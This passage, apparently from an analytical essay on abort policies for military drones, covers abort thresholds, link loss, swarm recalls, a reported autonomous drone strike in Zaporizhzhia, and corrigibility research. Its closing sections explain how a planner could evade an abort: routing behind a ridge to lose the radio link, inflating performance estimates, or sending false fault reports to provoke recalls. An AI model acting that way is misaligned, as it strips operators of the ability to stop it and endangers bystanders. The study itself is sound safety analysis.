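That result depends on the simulation's assumption that a false red light in one minute doesn't make another more likely in the next. Many real faults would violate this assumption. An iced sensor, for example, would keep making the same mistake, and the model would treat the run of red lights as strong evidence of a defect, as the CUSUM chart would with clustered failures.

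The best policy also takes time to calculate. The researchers' improved method needed nearly six hours, compared with 63 hours for the standard one. They run the calculation before the flight, and the drone then only looks up the answer. If a commander wanted to change the cost assigned to a lost drone in the middle of a four-hour mission, the mission would end before a new policy was ready.

### Harm from a machine that still works

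Nearly half of the work that Rodrigues and colleagues reviewed concerned uncrewed aircraft, and military missions motivated many of the models. Yet all 59 papers either maximised the chance of completing the mission while keeping the chance of losing the machine below a limit, minimised the total cost of failed missions and lost machines, or did both.

Some models can include damage to other people or property, but only as part of the cost of a breakdown. Levitin and Finkelstein mention environmental damage as one of the costs of losing a component. *Optimal aborting and performance policy in resource constrained missions* (Luo, Xing and Levitin, 2026) lets the cost of a system failure vary between phases of a mission, so a planner could assign a higher cost to a crash over a town than to one over a desert.

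A misbehaving weapon can do most of its harm while flying normally. Suppose the 40-site aircraft has a corrupted target library and attacks lorries, but its engine and controls work perfectly. Its failure rate is zero, so the standard calculation gives a loss of 0 for carrying on and 1 for aborting. By that calculation, the commander should carry on even if certain of the fault.

The repair is to add the harm that a defective aircraft would be expected to do to others if it continued. Call this *D*, measured on the same scale as the other costs. With 1.2 hours left, the threshold for the original defect becomes

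$$p = \frac{1}{2.71 - 1.97 + D} = \frac{1}{0.74 + D}$$

If *D* is 2, the commander should abort when the probability of a defect exceeds 0.365, almost the same threshold as with three hours left and no harm to others. Counting the harm therefore justifies an abort on fairly weak evidence where it was never worthwhile before, even though at this *D* the harm is valued at less than half an aircraft.

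| Expected harm to others (*D*) | Threshold with 3 hours left | Threshold with 1.2 hours left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.371 | Never abort |
| 2 | 0.213 | 0.365 |
| 20 | 0.044 | 0.048 |

When the harm is large, the threshold depends almost entirely on it and very little on the time left. In practice, *D* would also be larger early in the mission, because each remaining site is another chance to attack the wrong vehicle. A defective aircraft with 40 sites left could do up to ten times as much harm as one with four.

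The threshold is 1/*D* for the aircraft with the perfect engine and the corrupted target library. If *D* is 2, the commander should abort when the library is more likely than not to be corrupted.

If commanders abort whenever the probability of a defect reaches 5 per cent, 19 of every 20 aircraft they recall right at that threshold will be healthy. With a *D* of 20, this is still worthwhile, since one defective aircraft does about as much harm as 20 wasted missions. But an air force that recalled so many healthy aircraft might soon look for reasons to raise the threshold, such as a claim that *D* was too high.

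*D* includes only the harm that aborting would prevent. If the aircraft might still attack lorries on its way home after an abort, the commander has to subtract that expected harm from *D*. In the example with four sites left, if the aircraft is certain to be defective, aborting is worthwhile only if it prevents harm worth at least 0.26.

Someone must also decide how many aircraft a driver's life is worth, which raises the same difficulty as choosing the weights in a mission goal function. In some cases a commander may not have to make this comparison, because the law can require them to cancel an attack whatever the mission would lose.

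The standard calculation also omits the performance shortfall, which is the TNO framework's first reason to abort. In most of these models, a mission counts as complete if the machine survives to the end, however badly it performed. Rodrigues and colleagues note that low performance could itself be a reason to abort, but they list this as a subject for future models.

Including a defect's effect on mission success would make aborts more attractive, because less is lost by aborting a mission that is already failing. If a defect means that the aircraft cannot achieve its mission even if it survives, the commander gives up nothing by recalling a defective aircraft. In that case, with 1.2 hours left and no harm to others, the abort threshold is 0.78, whereas the original calculation never recommended an abort.

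### Unknown failure rates and a deliberate enemy

The worked example assumes that the commander knows how quickly a defective aircraft fails. Moderate errors in this rate do not change the threshold much. With three hours left and no harm to others, halving the rate from 0.5 to 0.25 per hour raises the threshold from 0.37 to 0.49, and doubling it to 1 raises the threshold to 0.39. But if the true rate is 0.1, the threshold is 0.93, and a commander who assumed 0.5 would recall many aircraft that should have continued.

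Engineers can estimate such rates for a drone that has flown thousands of inspections, but a new weapon has no comparable record, and peacetime tests may not show how it would fail in war. Sun and colleagues leave uncertain failure and sensor error rates to future work.

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Mission Abort Planning Integrating Bayesian Parameter Learning*, let the policy learn how quickly a particular machine accumulates damage during the mission. In their numerical tests, costs were 44 to 62 per cent higher with a fixed abort threshold than with this method, and 12 to 30 per cent higher when the rate was learned offline. These differences are larger than those in the drone study, which suggests that individual machines can vary too much for one rule to suit them all. But learning in flight needs regular damage readings, so it cannot establish the rate of a fault that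 an aircraft has never had. It is also a poor way to find out how often a weapon attacks lorries, because each observation would be an attack.

An enemy is harder to model than an unknown shock rate. Levitin and Finkelstein write about hostile environments, but they model the hostility as shocks that arrive at random, at a known average rate. In another of their examples, two drones deliver cargo through electronic interference. A drone that aborts descends to where the interference is weaker, and a technician has to steer it around obstacles. There is only one control station, so if both drones abort, the second must wait until the first has landed or crashed. The model allows for random interference sometimes forcing both to abort at about the same time, but an enemy who knew there was only one station would try to cause this every time.

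Enemies can also exploit the abort rule. If an aircraft turns back after the first shock in the first quarter of its mission, one short burst of jamming soon after take-off is enough to send it home undamaged. Requiring more shocks before an abort would make this harder, but it would also keep damaged aircraft in the air. The low thresholds that protect bystanders have the same weakness, because an enemy can end the mission by creating only a 5 per cent suspicion of a defect.

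Despite these limits, a commander can use the calculation to see which figure a decision depends on and whether an abort would shorten the danger at all. But Rodrigues and colleagues found no evidence that anyone uses mission-abort policies of this kind in practice, so there is no operational record of how well the thresholds work, even for ordinary breakdowns where nobody is trying to manipulate the thresholds.

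## How an abort is carried out, and when it cannot be

A commander who decides to abort must also choose what to stop. In the example of the aircraft searching 40 sites, the commander could cancel a single attack or recall the aircraft with half its sites unsearched. No abort stops everything, since even destroying the aircraft leaves wreckage falling towards the ground.

| Order | What it stops | What it leaves running |
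|---|---|---|
| Hold fire (US air defence) | New shots at a target and missiles already flying towards it | The launcher, its radar and attacks on other targets |
| Cease fire (US air defence) | New shots | Missiles in flight, which complete their attack |
| Break off an attack in flight | The current dive or approach | An armed munition with limited fuel |
| Redirect | The attack on the original target | The flight, and possibly an explosion somewhere else |
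| Circle | Progress through the mission | The flight, the fuel use and the fault |
| Return | The rest of the mission | The flight home, with any unused weapons |
| Shut down | Engine, sensors and weapons | Momentum, and an obstacle that may hold live ammunition |
| Self-destruct | The weapon itself | Debris, which keeps moving forward as it falls |

The US forces' list of radio code words, the Air Land Sea Space Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), distinguishes between two orders to stop shooting, "hold fire" and "cease fire". "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing at a target and destroy the missiles in flight, whereas "cease fire" does not call for destroying them. Under an older edition, the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multiservice Brevity Codes* (2002), crews given a cease-fire order are to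 complete the intercept if weapons are in flight.

If a crew has launched two missiles at an aircraft and then learns that it is friendly, "hold fire" may save the pilot, while "cease fire" only prevents a third launch. If the aircraft is hostile and the crew only wants to save ammunition, "cease fire" is the right order. It also avoids scattering pieces of the two missiles over the area below.

The 2025 list marks "hold fire" as a term whose meaning differs from NATO's, so a multinational crew would need to agree on its meaning before an emergency. For attacks, the list also limits "abort" to the time before weapons release, a limit the 2002 edition did not have. After release, the options depend on the munition.

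### Turning a weapon away after release

Operators can call off some munitions very late in an attack. Switchblade, a small, tube-launched American munition, sends video to its operator, who can abort the attack during the final approach and send the munition around again. Harop, a larger Israeli munition that can circle for hours, can also abandon an attack on its operator's order and resume circling.

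After a wave-off, the munition and its warhead still have to come down somewhere if the operator finds no other target. The smaller Switchblade, for example, can stay in the air for perhaps 15 minutes and has no landing gear.

The crew guiding a laser-guided bomb can sometimes steer it onto empty ground by moving the laser spot, but only while they still control the laser and the bomb has enough height to change course. The Air Land Sea Space Application Center's list uses "goalie" for a second platform that stands by to guide a weapon if the first platform's guidance fails after release. The backup is meant to help the weapon hit its target, but a working backup also preserves the chance to steer the weapon away.

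Self-destruction is the most drastic option. On test ranges, a safety officer tracks each missile and calculates where it would land if its engine stopped. If that point approaches the edge of the safe area, the officer sends a command to a flight termination system on board, which cuts the engine or breaks up the missile with explosives. The system typically has its own receivers and batteries, so it can work even if the guidance computer has failed.

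The officer has to act early because debris travels. If the 40-site aircraft blew up while flying level at 1,500 metres and 100 metres per second, its wreckage would take about 17 seconds to fall. Ignoring air resistance, it would land this far ahead:

$$d = v\sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}} = 100 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1500}{9.81}} \approx 1{,}750 \text{ metres}$$

An operator who waited until the aircraft was over the edge of a village would drop the wreckage on the village or beyond it.

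Engineers fit termination systems mainly for tests. On a weapon in service, the equipment adds weight and cost, and an enemy who learned the destruct command could send it. Air-defence missiles that can destroy themselves are a partial exception, and the "hold fire" order depends on that ability.

### Safe places to stop

A ground vehicle driving at 36 kilometres per hour can stop in about 10 metres. Stopping is a good fallback for most faults, although a vehicle that stops on a narrow road may trap the convoy behind it, and one that stops near the enemy may be captured.

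A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay up. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports that an Altius drone fell uncontrollably from 2.4 kilometres during a test over a US air base. An aircraft that shut down in response to a fault would also fall. It could circle instead, but that uses fuel.

If the 40-site aircraft aborts halfway through its sites, it has two hours of planned flying left and needs one to get home, so it can circle for up to an hour while engineers look for the fault. With four sites left, it can circle for only 12 minutes without using its reserve. US pilots call the fuel level they need for recovery "bingo", and set a higher level, "joker", at which they should start to leave. An uncrewed aircraft needs similar limits in its abort rules, or a long wait for a decision could leave it unable to reach its base.

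Idling is an obvious fallback for a boat because it can stop without sinking, but an idle boat can still be a hazard to other vessels. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025, as quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, that the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats in a test that May when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them to shore, finishing at nine the next morning.

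The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats idled because they failed to follow instructions. The article does not describe the idling as a deliberate safety measure, though stopping is a sensible response to an order that the software cannot use. But four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril, which makes the boats' Lattice software, replied that the failures reported in the press were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests.

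Another test that July ended in a collision. Reuters reported that one drone boat stalled off California and that a second rammed it while officials were trying to fix a software fault. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a grey boat adrift and a black one approaching at high speed, then riding up after it hit a wave. The grey boat's engine was no longer a danger, but for idling to be safe there, the other boats also had to register that it had stopped and keep clear.

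One of the two boats was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC). The Navy has since put the GARC through its first live-fire training exercise, according to Barrett (2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). If an armed boat stops at sea, someone may have to approach it without knowing whether its weapons are safe.

### From the alarm to the turn

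An order to abort passes through several people and machines, each of which adds delay. The figures below are illustrative and describe a small munition that an operator watches over a data link.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The monitor confirms the problem and sends an alarm | 2 seconds |
| The alarm reaches the operator's display | 1 second |
| The operator notices it, understands it and decides | 8 seconds |
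| The operator enters and confirms the order | 2 seconds |
| The message reaches the munition | 1 second |
| The munition checks the message and passes it to the steering | 1 second |
| The munition turns far enough to miss | 2 seconds |
| **Total** | **17 seconds** |

The eight seconds for the operator are the least certain figure, because people can overlook or misread an alarm. If the operator first has to ask the commander for permission, a short radio call could easily add another ten seconds.

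The display has to identify the munition, the problem and the time remaining. An alarm that reads only "target confidence low" leaves the operator to find the munition on a map and estimate its distance from the target. The video is also slightly delayed. With a one-second delay, a munition travelling at 50 metres per second is 50 metres closer to the target than it appears.

The munition must then check that the order is real. Code words alone cannot prove this, because they shorten messages without securing them. The US list has separate words for these security functions, with "authenticate" for a coded challenge and "gingerbread" for suspected voice imitation on a radio channel. A data link authenticates an order with a cryptographic code that only someone with the right key can produce.

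An enemy could record a genuine abort order and replay it during the next mission, so designers add a timestamp or sequence number to each message, and the munition rejects old ones. If the munition's clock has drifted, it may also reject a current order. Looser checks would let more genuine orders through but also make it easier for an enemy to divert the munition.

An acknowledgement may show only that the radio received the abort order. The order still has to reach the software that chooses the system's actions, the software has to accept it, and the resulting command has to reach the engine or control surfaces.

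An accident a few weeks before the July collision shows a break in this last stretch. A support boat was towing a drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The captain was rescued. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that faulty software and human mistakes contributed to both this accident and the collision. One problem was poor communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software.

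The operator therefore needs evidence of how the vehicle is moving, such as a change of heading or an engine speed of zero. For a vehicle under tow, a switch that physically disconnects the engine would be better, because a program could not reconnect it.

### Twenty seconds or three

The abort window for a single attack is at most the distance to the target divided by the munition's speed. If a munition is 1 kilometre from its target when the monitor first detects trouble, and flies at 50 metres per second, the window is

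$$\frac{1000}{50} = 20 \text{ seconds}$$

The 17-second chain fits with three seconds to spare. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the window is only 3.3 seconds, and the munition hits its target before the operator can read the alarm.

Replacing the operator with an automatic decision would not be enough, because it would remove ten seconds from the chain and leave seven. Even if the munition decided for itself, with no message to send, it would still take two seconds to confirm the problem and two to turn. A fast weapon would have to detect a problem sooner or turn harder than this one.

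The same arithmetic gives the distance at which the first sign of trouble has to appear:

$$\text{distance needed} = \text{speed} \times \text{length of the chain}$$

For a 17-second chain, this distance is 850 metres at the lower speed and 5.1 kilometres at the higher. If the fast munition's camera cannot tell a radar vehicle from a lorry until the munition is 2 kilometres away, the operator cannot abort in time based on what the camera shows. The decision has to come before release, or the planners have to choose a slower weapon.

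A slow munition can also leave little time for an abort. Suppose a bus turns into the road when the slower munition is 250 metres from its target. The window is then five seconds, however long the munition has been in the air. An operator who is already watching the video, with a thumb on the wave-off button, might react in one second. Sending the message, checking it and turning the munition would take another four. That uses the whole window, so a one-second video delay would make the abort too late.

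The two seconds for the turn are not fixed. A munition that turns at 2 g moves about 40 metres sideways in that time, which may be enough for a small warhead but not for a large one. It also has to turn towards an empty space, so the operator or the software needs the location of one.

Even in the slower case, the three spare seconds may not be enough if the link is poor. If the console repeats an order every second until the munition acknowledges it, it can send the order four times before time runs out. If half the messages get through, the chance that at least one arrives is 94 per cent. If jamming cuts the success rate to one in five, the chance falls to 59 per cent.

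### When the link fails

A link is lost when the communication path between operator and system fails. Short interruptions are common, so designers set a time limit after which the system treats the link as lost and follows a rule chosen before launch. The simplest rules are to abort or to continue.

Suppose that 5 of every 100 missions involve a dangerous defect, that 30 lose their link, and that the two are unrelated. If every aircraft that loses its link continues, about 1.5 defective ones will fly on with nobody able to stop them. If they all abort, 30 missions end early, and 28.5 of those aircraft are healthy. By the abort thresholds calculated earlier, aborting them all is worthwhile only if the expected harm to others is around 20 times the loss from a failed mission.

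A lost link may itself indicate a defect, since a power fault can disable both the radio and the navigation system, much as one fault disabled several systems on the F-16 at Osan. If defective aircraft lose their link 60 per cent of the time and healthy ones 30 per cent, a lost link raises the probability that an aircraft is defective from 5 to nearly 10 per cent.

An enemy can exploit either rule. If the aircraft aborts when it loses its link, a jammer can send it home without damaging it. If it continues, jamming can keep the operator from correcting a mistake. An enemy who had already shifted the aircraft's position reading by two kilometres would have good reason to jam the link next, before anyone noticed the error and recalled the aircraft.

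A staged rule avoids some of this. After losing its link, the aircraft could keep flying its route but start no new attacks, and turn for home if contact did not return within ten minutes. It would lose the chance to attack at about three sites. The enemy could still protect a radar by placing a jammer beside it, but the jammer's transmissions would make it a target for other weapons.

The first version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in 2012, had a rule of this kind for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications failed, the weapon could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already chosen. Under the same rule, an autonomous weapon would have to hold fire, since nobody has chosen individual targets for it.

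Lost-link rules are software and can fail. In August 2010, US Navy operators lost contact with a Fire Scout uncrewed helicopter during a test flight in Maryland. The helicopter should have turned back automatically, but a software fault prevented this, and it entered restricted airspace near Washington before the operators regained control.

Designers can also avoid jamming of the control link by removing the link. Litnarovych (2026), in *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered*, reported on 3 July that Russia had begun using a version of its Molniya strike drone without the control antenna that made earlier models vulnerable to electronic warfare. A Ukrainian specialist said that one drone carried only a camera and a computer. Such a drone is in effect one that lost its link before take-off and is programmed to continue its mission when that happens.

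### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Three days later, on 6 July, a small Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. The New York Times published an account of the attack in August, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). According to the drone experts and Ukrainian officers Kramer interviewed, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it would choose its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall on the way in and exploded.

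Investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator. They found small Nvidia computers, stored terrain images for navigation and code that showed which kinds of object the drones were trained to attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six and that none of them was transmitting.

Radio silence alone would not rule out an abort, because a drone can receive an order without transmitting anything. The missing antennas are stronger evidence that an abort was impossible. If the investigators are right, nobody could have stopped the drone after launch, whatever they saw it do.

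The evidence comes mostly from Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war. They showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its computer. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and Meduza reports the lack of antennas as a finding about the drones as a group. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) states more firmly that forensic analysis showed this particular drone had no links to an operator. That seems likely, because the investigators examined its wreckage along with the others, but the published details support it only indirectly.

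A radio might not have saved anyone. The drone hit the wall while trying to reach the petrol station, so the first visible sign of trouble may have come only seconds before the explosion. Aborting the attack would also have left an armed drone over a city, with no obviously safe place to go.

The power to abort protects bystanders only if the person who holds it wants to protect them, and this drone's operators might not have wanted to stop it anyway. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming at petrol pumps and propane tanks in its tests of autonomous drones in the city. The operators meant to fly an explosive drone at a petrol station, and the malfunction was that it hit the wall.

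Without a link, any abort has to come from rules on board. The drone could carry a timer, a map of forbidden areas or an instruction to turn away if its camera detects people. Someone has to set each of these before launch, and nobody can correct it in flight. Castellanos-Jankiewicz similarly argues that once a drone is jammed, only the inputs from before launch still matter for legal responsibility.

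### Aborting one drone or all of them

An abort is harder when drones attack together. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes ten autonomous drones that struck a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. Their Ukrainian maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said of the area selected for such an attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If a civilian had walked into that field, every drone that might attack them would have had to break off to save them.

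If an abort order has a 95 per cent chance of reaching any one drone, independently of the others, the chance that it reaches all ten is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

For a 99 per cent chance of stopping all ten drones, each would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of receiving the order. Sending it three times would achieve this if the failures were independent. The failures would not be independent if one hill blocked the signal to half the group, or if one jammer covered all of it.

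Some swarms pass messages from drone to drone, which extends their range but adds delay. If each relay takes one second, a drone five relays away receives the order five seconds late. In the slower attack described above, the chain had only three seconds to spare.

Recalling a single drone can also fail to stop an attack when drones share targets. Suppose one drone has mistaken a bus for a radar vehicle and shared the target with the group. The operator recalls it, but the software that assigns tasks then gives the bus to another drone. To stop the attack, the operator also has to cancel the target and delete the false identification from every drone that received it. If the recalled drone was relaying messages, its departure may cut off others that still need orders.

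Aborting the whole group avoids the need to find the faulty member, but it sends every aircraft to its fallback state at once. Ten aircraft circling the same point at the same height may collide, so planners must give each a separate height and a place in the landing queue. The problem resembles Levitin and Finkelstein's example, in which two drones share one control station and eight more are in the queue.

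In a different design, the operator's console sends permission to continue every five seconds instead of sending an order to stop. A drone that misses three signals in a row breaks off its attack. The drones break off 10 to 15 seconds after the operator withdraws permission. Each could fly up to 750 metres in that time, so this method is too slow for the last part of an attack.

It also causes false aborts. If each signal has a 5 per cent chance of being lost, there is about a one in four chance that at least one healthy drone in a group of ten will abort during a 20-minute attack. Requiring more missed signals would make this rarer, but the drones would then take longer to stop. An enemy who jammed the channel for 15 seconds could still make the whole group abort.

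## Why a system built to pursue a goal might not accept an abort

An aircraft's planning software could keep an abort order from reaching the aircraft, as a jammer can, even with no fault or enemy involved. An aborted mission usually scores worse under the goal function than a completed one, so a planner that can predict aborts and influence how likely they are will favour plans that avoid them.

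Suppose the 40-site aircraft is flying the high plan in clear weather, where a completed mission is worth 0.86. If the operator aborts halfway, the aircraft has handled about 19 sites correctly and lands with its fuel reserve intact, which scores 0.8 × 19/40 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.58. If the planner predicts a 10 per cent chance of such an abort, the plan is worth

$$0.9 \times 0.86 + 0.1 \times 0.58 \approx 0.83$$

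Another route runs behind a ridge that blocks the radio link, and the aircraft has orders to continue if it loses the link. The detour burns more fuel, so a completed mission scores only 0.84, but the planner proposes it because no abort order can reach the aircraft there. Nobody programmed the planner to evade its operator, and its explanation to the commander might mention only sites and fuel.

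A system does not need a survival instinct to resist an abort. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a remark by Stuart Russell, a co-author: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Under the TNO framework, the system supplies the performance estimates, so it could also avoid an abort by making them too optimistic. This is easier than taking a detour because it uses no fuel. If the software that maximises the mission score also produces the estimates, it could come to inflate them, so separate software should produce them.

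### Rewarding the abort

Giving an aborted mission a better score may not solve the problem. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves that the system can gain by preventing a shutdown if the score for shutting down is too low, or by provoking one if it is too high.

If every aborted mission in the example scores *c*, the ridge route has a higher expected score than the ordinary one whenever *c* is below 0.66. If the aircraft can also fly erratically, doing so has a higher expected score than flying normally whenever *c* is above about 0.88. This assumes that erratic flight lowers the score of a completed mission by 0.02 and raises the chance of an abort from 10 to 60 per cent.

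When *c* is between 0.66 and 0.88, neither trick is worthwhile for the planner, but only because both carry a penalty. Without those penalties, the planner would have a reason to influence the operator at any value of *c* other than 0.86, the score for a completed mission.

Erratic flying is a mild way to provoke an abort. Soares and colleagues warn that a system that cannot press its own shutdown button might deliberately cause harm to get people to press it. For an armed aircraft, the surest way to be recalled might be to attack something outside its permitted area.

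*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends building systems that seek shutdown. It argues that this manipulation problem is not so serious, because a system that could reach its own off-button would press it. That might be a useful safeguard against an AI that escapes human control, but an aircraft that shut itself down at the first opportunity would crash.

### Making the system indifferent

A fixed score for aborting would also become wrong as conditions changed. In cloud, the high plan is worth only 0.66, so an abort worth 0.86 would be a prize. Utility indifference adjusts the score to match. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, gave an early version, motivated by an AI that people want to be able to destroy before it turns against them. Soares and colleagues define the combined function as

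$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if no abort order arrives} \\ U_S + f & \text{if an abort order arrives} \end{cases}$$

$$f = E[U_N \mid \text{no abort}] - E[U_S \mid \text{abort}]$$

Here *U_N* is the ordinary goal function, *U_S* rewards stopping properly, and *E* is the expected value. The correction *f* makes the two cases equally valuable on average, whichever plan the system chooses. The planner then ranks plans as if no abort could happen, so it chooses the ordinary route at 0.86 over the ridge route at 0.84. If an abort order arrives, the system follows *U_S* and stops.

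The correction may fail if the compensation is calculated too late. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that calculates it only once the system has reached a point where someone can press the button. The system may still gain by avoiding that point, as the aircraft does behind the ridge.

Even the better version gives the system no reason to keep the abort working. If the ridge route saved fuel and scored 0.87, the planner would take it and lose the link. Soares and colleagues prove that such a system would make no sacrifice, however small, to preserve its ability to shut down. In their example, a system that writes control software for heavy machinery puts no effort into making the machines obey the stop button. *Human Control* (2023) similarly describes the system as acting as if no shutdown instruction could occur.

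The planner values a plan by its average result when no abort happens, so it can also gain by causing aborts in bad conditions. The high plan averages 0.82 over clear and cloudy weather. If the aircraft sent a false fault report whenever it met cloud, and the operator always recalled it, only the clear missions would run without an abort. Those are worth 0.86, so the planner would count this as a gain of 0.04. In the original example of this problem, a machine builds a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever a coin lands tails.

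Soares and colleagues set five conditions for a system: it should stop when told, not prevent the order, not provoke it, build only systems that also obey shutdown orders, and otherwise pursue its goal. They found no utility function that met all five. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet these conditions across a class of problems in which the system can tamper with its own reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), however, proposes a way to modify any goal so that it meets four of the conditions, with an extension to cover any systems that the modified system builds.

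### Learning to avoid interruptions

A system can learn to avoid aborts without predicting what its operator will do. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. It earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the walk outside, carrying boxes earns an average of 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Similarly, if operators often aborted training flights near a boundary, an aircraft might learn to neglect the sites there.

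Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own behaviour, not as part of the task. Whether the robot then learns the right lesson depends on the learning rule. A common rule called Q-learning estimates the value of an action from

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Q-learning estimates an action's value as the immediate reward *r* plus the value *Q* of the best action *a′* available in the next situation *s′*, with that second value discounted by γ (gamma). If a person forces the robot to do something else next, the best available action is still the same, so the estimate does not change. Another rule, Sarsa, uses the next action the robot actually takes, so forced stops lower the estimated value of the actions that came before them. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by making Sarsa use an action the robot would have chosen itself.

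Their proof requires the robot to keep exploring, so during training it must sometimes ignore the button. Under one schedule they prove sufficient, the chance of ignoring a press is a constant divided by the logarithm of the number of steps so far. With a constant of 1, the robot would ignore 7 per cent of presses after a million steps. A smaller constant would reduce this but leave less room for exploration. Ignored presses are acceptable in a simulator but could kill civilians in the field, so a weapon that relied on this method would have to finish learning before deployment.

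They also assume that the designers have specified the right reward. They do not show whether methods that adjust behaviour directly, without estimating the value of each action, are as easy to fix.

### The off-switch game

Indifference and safe interruptibility both make a system plan as if nobody will stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead ask when a system would do better by letting a person decide. In their game, a robot tries to maximise value for a human but is unsure how valuable its proposed action is. It can act without asking the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

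Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. A perfect supervisor allows every good action and stops every bad one:

$$\text{acting} = 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-30) = 2$$

$$\text{deferring} = 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$$

If the supervisor makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

$$0.8 \times 10(1 - e) + 0.2 \times (-30)e = 8 - 14e$$

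Deferring is worth more than acting alone, which is worth 2, only while *e* is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula that allows different error rates for good and bad actions. Deferring is worth 2 if the operator approves everything and 0 if the operator stops everything.

An allowance of 43 per cent is generous, but it shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

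| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect supervisor | Deferring is better if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| 95% | 8 | 9.5 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 3% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by deferring to a perfect supervisor, and loses by deferring to one who makes mistakes. Refusing to defer is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a weapon system could use the same reasoning to ignore an operator with poor video, or an abort order that might come from the enemy.

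They conclude that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that, when the human is fallible, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if the robot is uncertain.

Uncertainty may not be enough to make a system accept an abort, however. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that a system might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn what people really prefer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that a system with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn from that source and then decide, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge.

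The game also assumes that the system is already trying to serve the human's real interests, and *Corrigibility Transformation* calls getting a system to do this a difficult open problem. Soares and colleagues had made a similar objection, using the example of a system told to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It could be unsure which drug satisfies people most but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

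### When the goal function is fixed

The TNO framework keeps the goal function fixed, so the planner can be unsure about the facts but treats the value of each outcome as certain. It may still gain by deferring to an operator about the facts, for example when the operator has a better image and can see that a supposed radar vehicle is a lorry.

The difficulty arises when the operator disagrees with the function itself. In the earlier example, the function favours skipping the second passes that would protect lorry drivers. If the operator aborts to protect the drivers, the planner can only treat the order as an error. It therefore calculates no benefit from deferring, although this is when the commander most needs the abort to work.

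Designers therefore have to build the abort outside the goal function, so that it works whatever score the system assigns to being stopped. The receiver and the switch should be beyond the planner's control, like the backup controllers and physical disconnects described earlier. The planner should not use predictions of the operator's aborts when it ranks plans. Such a planner might lose the link by accident, so a red line should also exclude routes without radio coverage.

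Soares and colleagues would regard external controls as second best. They argue that designers should remove the incentive to resist, because a sufficiently capable system might find a way around any restraint. But external controls seem adequate for a planner that can only choose routes and targets.

### Which systems this concerns

Soares and colleagues say that it is easy to program simple systems to stop at the press of a button. The problem arises only when a system can consider options such as disabling its shutdown code or manipulating the people in charge. Most fielded weapons do not plan about their operators. Phalanx, for example, compares tracks with a preset profile, and that comparison does not involve the operator. The planner in the ridge example does not need human-level intelligence, but it must be able to connect its choice of route with the chance of an abort.

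In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that, even for advanced AI, the case for expecting a system to resist shutdown needs more assumptions than its supporters often state. He examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which shows that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it expects to do better when nobody presses it.

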